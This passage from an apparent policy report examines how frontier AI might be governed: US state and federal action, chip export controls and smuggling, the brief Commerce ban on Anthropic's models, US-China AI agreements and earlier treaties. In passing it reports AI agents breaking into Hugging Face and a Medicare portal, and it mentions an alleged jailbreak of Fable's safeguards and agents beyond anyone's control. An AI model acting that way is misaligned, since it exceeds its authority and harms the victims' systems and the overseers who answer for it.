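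States can investigate AI companies too. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The governor has signed two more AI safety bills and ordered research into a kill switch, CBS News reports in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, these officials have more direct power over them than most national governments do.

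Congress could remove much of this state law with one statute. "Pre-emption" means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. AI companies often want it because they would have one set of rules to follow, but if the federal rule is weak or missing, pre-emption mainly removes obligations.

In June 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year block on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Hawley, several Republican colleagues and the Republican governor of Arkansas opposed the block, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws, but an order can't repeal them, so the administration would have to persuade the courts or Congress to block them. Members of Congress still hadn't agreed on federal pre-emption of state AI laws in December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights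 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters, including 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans, called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking of superintelligence rather than their electricity bills.

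Investigations will change first. Democrats will choose the hearings and control the subpoenas, so they won't need Mike Johnson's help to question Altman under oath. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them.

New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Supporters could attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject. According to National Law Review, the best prospects are laws on children's online safety and chip export controls. Neither would regulate how American labs train their models.

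Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat should push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. The White House's March 2026 outline for legislation covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education. A compromise built around those subjects could easily leave out the dangers Congress has heard about since 2023.

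There are reasons to expect Congress to do more. Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she is more optimistic than a year ago because the public is paying attention and state laws have put pressure on Congress. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both have Republican sponsors. Another serious incident could bring in more Republicans, though a law written in the weeks after a disaster might not be a good one.

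### Whom Congress answers to

The Security Council and Hawley's subcommittee met a week apart and heard similar warnings about the same break-in, but neither reached a decision. Unlike the Council, the senators don't face a Chinese veto, and they can introduce a bill that would bind OpenAI and Anthropic once it took effect.

But only Americans elect Congress, and its members judge AI mainly by its effects on American security, jobs and prices. At Hawley's hearing, Kurt Gaudette, an executive at the cybersecurity firm Dragos, described how an attacker had used AI to try to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. His point was about poorly defended utilities in the United States.

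Foreigners would still benefit from some American laws. A statute that stopped a lab from building a model it couldn't control would protect them from that model as much as it protected Americans. A duty to report incidents to Washington would help them less, unless Congress also required the lab or the government to warn other countries. If Congress decided that beating China mattered more than slowing down, people in other countries would share the risk but couldn't vote against the members who chose it.

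## What do chip export controls reach that a treaty does not?

An American export control can bind a company from the day the Commerce Department publishes it, without anyone having to sign or ratify anything. It can also apply to companies in other countries. Since 2022 the United States has used such controls to decide who may have the chips that frontier AI runs on. In June 2026 it used the same powers against two AI models, and people all over the world lost access to those models.

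### Few makers, one law

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of those on sale, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest outside China. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these chips. It relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China.

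Chips are much easier to control than software. A model's parameters fit on a few hard drives, but a large AI data centre needs truckloads of hardware that only a handful of factories can produce.

Most of those factories are outside the United States. The United States reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American equipment, so the advanced AI chips it makes in Taiwan need an American licence to go to China. American officials can't raid a Taiwanese factory, but they can forbid American firms to supply a company that breaks the rule. TSMC would struggle to run its factories without those suppliers, and it earns most of its revenue from American customers.

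### The 4,800 line

The rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the multiplication stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different format. An H100, for many years Nvidia's standard AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and it scores about 15,800 either way.

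| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 |

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence under entry 3A090 of the American control list. A second test, performance density, divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. It applies from a score of 1,600 and catches small chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. A lower tier of controls starts at 2,400 for moderately dense chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and almost certainly kept its score of 2,368 below that threshold deliberately.

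TPP does not measure memory speed. The H20 calculates more slowly than the H100 but moves data in and out of memory faster, which makes it good at running trained models.

### Four years of rules and workarounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. That rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The aim was to keep China from buying such chips or making its own.

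The 2022 US export rule restricted a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia soon offered China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added a test of processing performance relative to chip area, and the new rule covered the H800. Nvidia then released the H20, which was designed to stay within the new limits.

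A December 2024 rule added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and applied American law to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, after TSMC-made circuits turned up in Huawei's AI processors, BIS told manufacturers to investigate the companies that order advanced chips from them.

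That same month, the outgoing Biden administration published its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and limited how many chips most of them could buy. Even some NATO members, such as Poland, were in the restricted middle tier. The rule would also have controlled exports of some models' parameters. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

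US policy on China then changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, this time because of the chip's memory. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with the government taking 25%. BIS wrote that policy into its rules in January 2026. Exporters still need a licence for chips that score 4,800 or more, but they can no longer assume it will be refused, since the H200 scores more than three times that limit.

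### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia H100 chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export.

BIS changed its position in November 2026. It announced a new rule on 15 November, filed it for public inspection on the 16th, and published it on the 19th, when it took effect, so sources date the rule differently. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit.

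The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, which is fairly typical for training, those chips would take about thirteen months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to run products or train modest models, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

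The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre in Brazil starts using its existing chips to serve a large Chinese customer, it needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so companies can't protect themselves by not asking.

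Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and its shipments are reported monthly. BIS added these countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorised users. It will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and has threatened responses that include import restrictions. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed similar trade penalties for countries that failed an international audit, whereas under the American rule Washington alone decides who has failed.

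BIS may have exceeded its powers in issuing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed one. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. According to the official announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

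Two months after Trump rejected any globalist scheme to control AI, his administration claimed some control over how a data centre in São Paulo uses its own machines. The two positions are consistent if he objects to other countries controlling American AI, but much less so if he objects to global rules in general.

### How the Dutch and the Japanese came in

American controls on chipmaking equipment would have achieved little if ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan had kept selling to China. Countries usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keeps common lists of sensitive goods. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so even this fairly small forum was unsuitable because Russia could block new controls.

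The United States went directly to the Dutch and Japanese governments. Under American pressure, the Netherlands let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China lapse in 2019. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on older but still advanced equipment, though they never published a text. Japan and the Netherlands then imposed controls under their existing export laws. Japan's controls, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect that July, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

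The Japanese and Dutch governments had their own security concerns about China, but they also knew that Washington could act without them. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source from San Diego, so the United States could have extended its own rule to cover them. The December 2024 rule extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment exported from listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. This was a fairly explicit offer that governments could avoid American control of their companies' equipment exports by running comparable controls themselves.

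The Dutch and Japanese rules were in force within about eight months of the understanding. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for signature for more than two years and is still not in force. The export rules moved quickly because only three governments had to agree, instead of 193, and none of them needed China's agreement.

### Do the chips get through?

Some chips are smuggled despite export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed a long supply chain, saying the chips leak from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang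 acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Huang had previously argued that there was no evidence of diversion to China, so his embarrassing admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, though it doesn't show how much. The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a nuisance or a major source of Chinese compute. Prosecutions don't show the total either, because they cover only the smuggling that is caught. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, on the same day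 that Trump said he would let China buy H200s legally.

#### Nvidia as its own inspector

The hearing also showed how much enforcement depends on the seller. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and is under investigation for smuggling, which it denies. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. But Nvidia kept publicly defending the company's dealings and gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of its sales, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026). Huang told senators that he hadn't informed his board or the government of a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, though his company was responsible for vetting hers. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled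 chips to China.

Nvidia now plans to hire a chief compliance officer and require customers to run software that tracks where its chips are. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone. He is probably right, but the government has its own conflict of interest. It has arranged to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China, and after Huang resigned in November, the vice-president called Nvidia's board to urge it to bring him back. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due to answer the committee's questions under oath and in private on 17 December.

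Two bipartisan bills in Congress would rely less on trust. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be able to report their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.

#### What China has done without them

Export controls are only one reason the United States has five times China's known AI supercomputing capacity, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. But the chip shortage does hamper Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

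China is closer in models partly because its engineers have become very good at doing more with less hardware. They may also be learning from American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of doing this, and chip controls do nothing to prevent it.

Huang has long argued that tight controls push China to develop its own chips. Huawei already sells AI processors, and in 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 even though Washington had allowed it. But China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls, so it would probably have pursued it anyway. The controls gave Huawei a protected market but denied its suppliers the chipmaking machines they need to supply it well. So far the shortage of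 machines seems to have mattered more, since people still smuggle Nvidia's best chips into China.

### Switching off a model

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the ban the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

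Fable and Mythos share the same underlying technology, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use. The government believed that somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards that could give an attacker Mythos's hacking abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

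Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security notes that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the method works for a model. One of the regulations Commerce cited deals with military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the order covered every foreigner. American law can treat handing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's parameters or code. Commerce could reply that a rival with enough answers can copy the model by distillation. But Commerce's own treatment of ordinary software weakens that argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving that program to a foreigner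 in the United States doesn't count as an export.

The diffusion rule's entry covering model parameters would have given the Commerce Department a stronger legal basis, but the Trump administration had already abandoned the rule, and it formally deleted the entry in November 2026. At least one company sued over the June order, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government future models for testing before release and to report malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence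 requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

A home state can therefore govern a model's release in every country within an afternoon. Users in Brazil or Japan lost a product that their own governments had never objected to, and got it back when the US government was satisfied. That speed would be valuable if a model were dangerous, but the letter gave no details of the danger, and the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. A foreign observer can't easily tell whether the United States was protecting the world from a hacking tool or punishing a difficult company. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent process.

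### What no licence covers

An American lab that trains a model on chips in Virginia and uses it in-house usually exports nothing, so BIS has no say in what safeguards the model has, if any. Export law was also irrelevant when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because both companies are American.

The June order is a partial exception, because Anthropic reportedly added a safeguard to Fable before the government lifted the controls. The threat of losing foreign customers can make a lab improve a finished product.

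The US Commerce Department could regulate training more directly by forbidding a lab's foreign staff to handle a model's parameters. Rozenshtein warns that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and would make it hard for American labs to recruit abroad. The rule could easily reduce safety.

As a way to govern frontier AI, chip export controls are stronger in enforcement than in scope. They bind companies, and people who violate them can go to prison. They limit frontier training in China by limiting access to hardware, but they don't restrict training in the United States, where most of it takes place.

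### A lever or a provocation?

Critics say the controls make it harder to govern AI internationally. Beijing regards them as an attempt to hold back its development, and it has little reason to trust safety proposals from a government that openly aims to win the AI race. China has also retaliated with its own export controls on rare earths and other minerals that Western industry needs. The labs' position adds to the difficulty, since Anthropic has asked for both global safety standards and tighter chip controls, and the controls would handicap its Chinese competitors. The developing countries that now need licences may also conclude that American rules on AI apply to them whether or not they support a UN process.

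Supporters of export controls reply that China will bargain only if the United States can offer something China wants, and access to chips is the obvious candidate. A longer American lead might also let American labs slow down without being overtaken. Control of the supply chain could later help inspectors check compliance with an agreement.

The H20 case supports part of this argument. When the administration allowed sales again in July 2025, Lutnick said the chips were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The chips were worth something to Beijing, but the United States traded them for minerals rather than a promise about AI safety. No public evidence suggests that the United States has offered China chips in exchange for limits on frontier training, although the two governments began talking about AI in September.

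Such an offer would also be difficult to get through Congress. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wants the door to China locked and says "the key must be thrown away", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). His position makes sense if the aim is to keep China behind for good. Anyone who wants to trade chips for a safety agreement needs to be able to loosen the controls, and should probably make the trade before Huawei's chips are good enough that China no longer needs Nvidia's.

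## Can the United States and China settle the rules between themselves?

Only the United States and China would need to agree on a trade of chips for safety, or on most rules for frontier training, because nearly all frontier labs are American or Chinese. If each government bound its own labs, the rules would leave out Mistral in France and a few developers in places such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but little else.

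So far the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, hold regular talks about AI, and set up a channel for AI incidents, but none of these agreements requires a lab to do anything.

### The case for two signatures

Two governments can agree on a text much faster than the 193 members of the United Nations can. If each government could see that the other was keeping a shared rule, the rule would also weaken the usual excuse for not slowing down, that a competitor would carry on.

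The United States and China also share some fears. Neither government gains if terrorists use a model to design a pathogen, or if an AI agent escapes human control in its banking system. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in September that the two countries, as leaders in AI, have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage it for good, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*.

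An American president can make an agreement with another government without the Senate's consent, but binding OpenAI and Anthropic to it would take a new law or an existing power such as export control. China's government could probably move faster, since it already makes companies register many chatbots before offering them to the public. The US government might therefore have more trouble than China's in binding its own labs, although American critics of a deal tend to worry that China wouldn't carry it out.

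### Lima and Washington

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

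Neither side gave up much by making the statement, because neither was known to want a machine deciding when to launch. Outsiders can't inspect either country's nuclear command system to check whether the statement is true, and it has no bearing on how a lab trains a model. But the two leaders did agree about one narrow danger, even though Xi attacked American controls on chips at the same meeting.

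The next agreement came from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. China's official text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists the outcomes. The seventh establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, sets the next exchange for November, and commits both sides to a communication channel for AI incidents.

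The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, has the same two items in nearly the same words. In it, the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and claims that both leaders agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

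Two matching texts are much better evidence of an agreement than one official's account of a conversation, but they leave out most of the details of how the agreement would work. The fact sheet doesn't define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each government would have to tell the other.

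Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, negotiated the arrangement with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent has suggested serious topics for it, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would bear more directly on the labs' work than anything else on the agenda, though a lab could ignore the results.

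The governments disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. In the same answer, he repeated that China wants the UN to have the central role.

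### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but this time the two sides' accounts of the meeting don't match.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

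The Chinese readout doesn't mention military uses of AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The only decision the readout attributes to both leaders is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi is therefore saying what he thinks the countries should do, which doesn't confirm what Bessent described.

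Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, since governments leave a lot out of readouts. But his wording contains two different rules. A naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break a rule that people must take part in "any" military decision, but a ban on autonomy in "major" actions would probably allow it.

Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation in two seconds is technically involved but has little time to judge whether it is right.

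Trump made a broader claim on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails. Still, the remark is a clear change of tone from September, when Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

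### The agreements against the four conditions

| Agreement | Addresses frontier development | Reaches the labs | Someone can check it | Breaking it costs something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | No | No | No | No set penalty |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Perhaps, if talks turn to testing | No | Only whether meetings happen | No set penalty |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Only after something goes wrong | No | Partly, if a hidden incident comes to light | Some loss of trust |
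| Military understanding, November 2026 | No | No | No | No set penalty |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Unknown | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown |

The incident channel does best because a government that hides an incident may be found out, as OpenAI's Australian break-in eventually was. That could embarrass the government and make its next assurance harder to believe. But the agreement binds at most the two governments, so a lab that kept quiet about an incident would not be breaking it.

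### What a hotline can do

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was a pair of teleprinters despite its nickname, the "red telephone". In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install it, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Washington had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages.

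The hotline was useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American warplanes were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. Suppose an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese electricity company during a test. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American servers and might think the US government was behind it. Washington could use the channel to tell them which lab was responsible and what the agents had done, and the lab could help the electricity company fix the vulnerability. The channel wouldn't stop the lab from running the same test again, just as the hotline didn't stop either superpower from building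 thousands more warheads.

Johnson knew where his planes were, but a president may not know what a company's agents are doing. If a lab is slow to report an incident, as OpenAI was with the Medicare break-in, its government may have nothing to tell the other government. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, and Congress hasn't passed any for frontier labs.

A government can also decline to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A duty to notify would help a little, because staying silent would then break a promise. The United States and the Soviet Union added such a duty in 1971, eight years after setting up their hotline, when they agreed to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Washington and Beijing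 could similarly define which AI incidents require notice, and Bessent's list of threats would be a reasonable start.

### Objections to a two-state deal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent's department had helped write the rule, so he was restricting China's access to AI hardware while negotiating with China about AI safety.

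Bessent sees no contradiction between agreeing on rules with China and competing with it. He said a ban on launching major operations without human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Lima statement suggests he is right about narrow agreements. Chip controls are a bigger obstacle to a limit on training, because they would lead Beijing to suspect that the limit was meant to keep China permanently behind.

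Neither government has accepted a slowdown. When Trump said in September that he wanted AI left as it was, he added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. That is only Trump's account of the Chinese view, but Xi described the competition as "a race of catching up with one another", which doesn't suggest a pause either. Without a slowdown, a deal could cover only measures that let labs keep moving fast, such as reporting incidents, testing models and blocking particular uses. Those measures would be worth having, but they wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the labs are close to building something they can't control.

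The talks could also collapse over something unrelated to AI. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Taiwan, trade and AI all came up in Shenzhen, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi there that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could drop an informal understanding on taking office.

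Open-weight models are harder for the two countries to control, because people can run them in countries outside the agreement. Companies in both countries publish such models, and DeepSeek has published some of China's best. The two governments could require tests before their labs publish any more, but the existing copies would stay in use. If training gets cheaper, labs elsewhere may also match today's most advanced models, and an agreement between only two countries would cover less of the world's AI each year.

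Other countries would have no say in a deal that affected them. The incident channel wouldn't have warned Australia about its Medicare portal, since the message would have gone to Beijing. The two powers might also agree on terms that benefited them but harmed everyone else, such as keeping their best models for their own companies and armed forces.

### From narrow deals to wider ones

Supporters of a two-state deal can reply that rivals have often started with a small agreement and let others join later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, a month after the hotline agreement. They opened the treaty to every state, and more than a hundred joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, grew out of drafts that Washington and Moscow had agreed between themselves.

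The test ban succeeded partly because it covered only explosions that each side could detect from a distance: those in the air, under water and in space. It left out underground tests because negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. China refused to sign, called the treaty a fraud, and exploded its first bomb the following year. Governments that Washington and Beijing leave out of an AI deal may react the same way.

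In a more recent case, Barack Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal companies' trade secrets for commercial gain. G20 leaders adopted the same principle two months later. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The G20 had agreed quickly, but its agreement had no means of enforcement, so the accusation led to no penalty under it.

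The next G20 summit is in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, at a resort that Trump's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, so they could explain their joint guardrails and invite others to adopt them.

The AI text already prepared for the leaders takes a different approach. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that G20 members backed the American "Carolina Principles" at a ministers' meeting in North Carolina around the start of September. It counts all twenty members as supporters, including China and Russia. However, Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that Washington had said it wouldn't invite South Africa to any G20 meeting this year. The principles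 encourage governments to write rules sector by sector, work closely with companies when they assess technology, and avoid creating new regulators. An existing agency could still enforce a rule on frontier training, but few have the expertise.

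## What do earlier treaties over privately made technology show?

Governments have made international rules for private industries before. People who want a treaty on frontier AI often cite the Montreal Protocol, which ended nearly all production of the gases that were thinning the ozone layer, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the recent minimum tax on multinational companies are cited less often, but both had to apply to private firms.

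The same five questions apply to each case: how many producers there were, whether they could sell something else instead, what their main home country wanted, how compliance was checked, and what the consequences were of breaking the rules or staying outside them.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and went into plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

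A few chemical companies made most of these gases. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the American firm DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The companies that reported their output made 749,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1986 and 807,000 in 1987. Western Europe made 376,000 tonnes of the 1987 total and the United States made 242,000, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989). The totals leave out the Soviet Union and China, which didn't report.

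DuPont spent about a decade resisting regulation of CFCs. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but gave up because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tried, and industry officials expected strict American regulation. In September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits.

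DuPont also had commercial reasons to support regulation. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which left American producers with too many factories and low prices. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could afford to develop them. Refrigerator makers could bear the higher price because the gas was a small part of their costs. But there would be no market for substitutes until governments restricted CFCs, so Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont needed the regulation to sell them.

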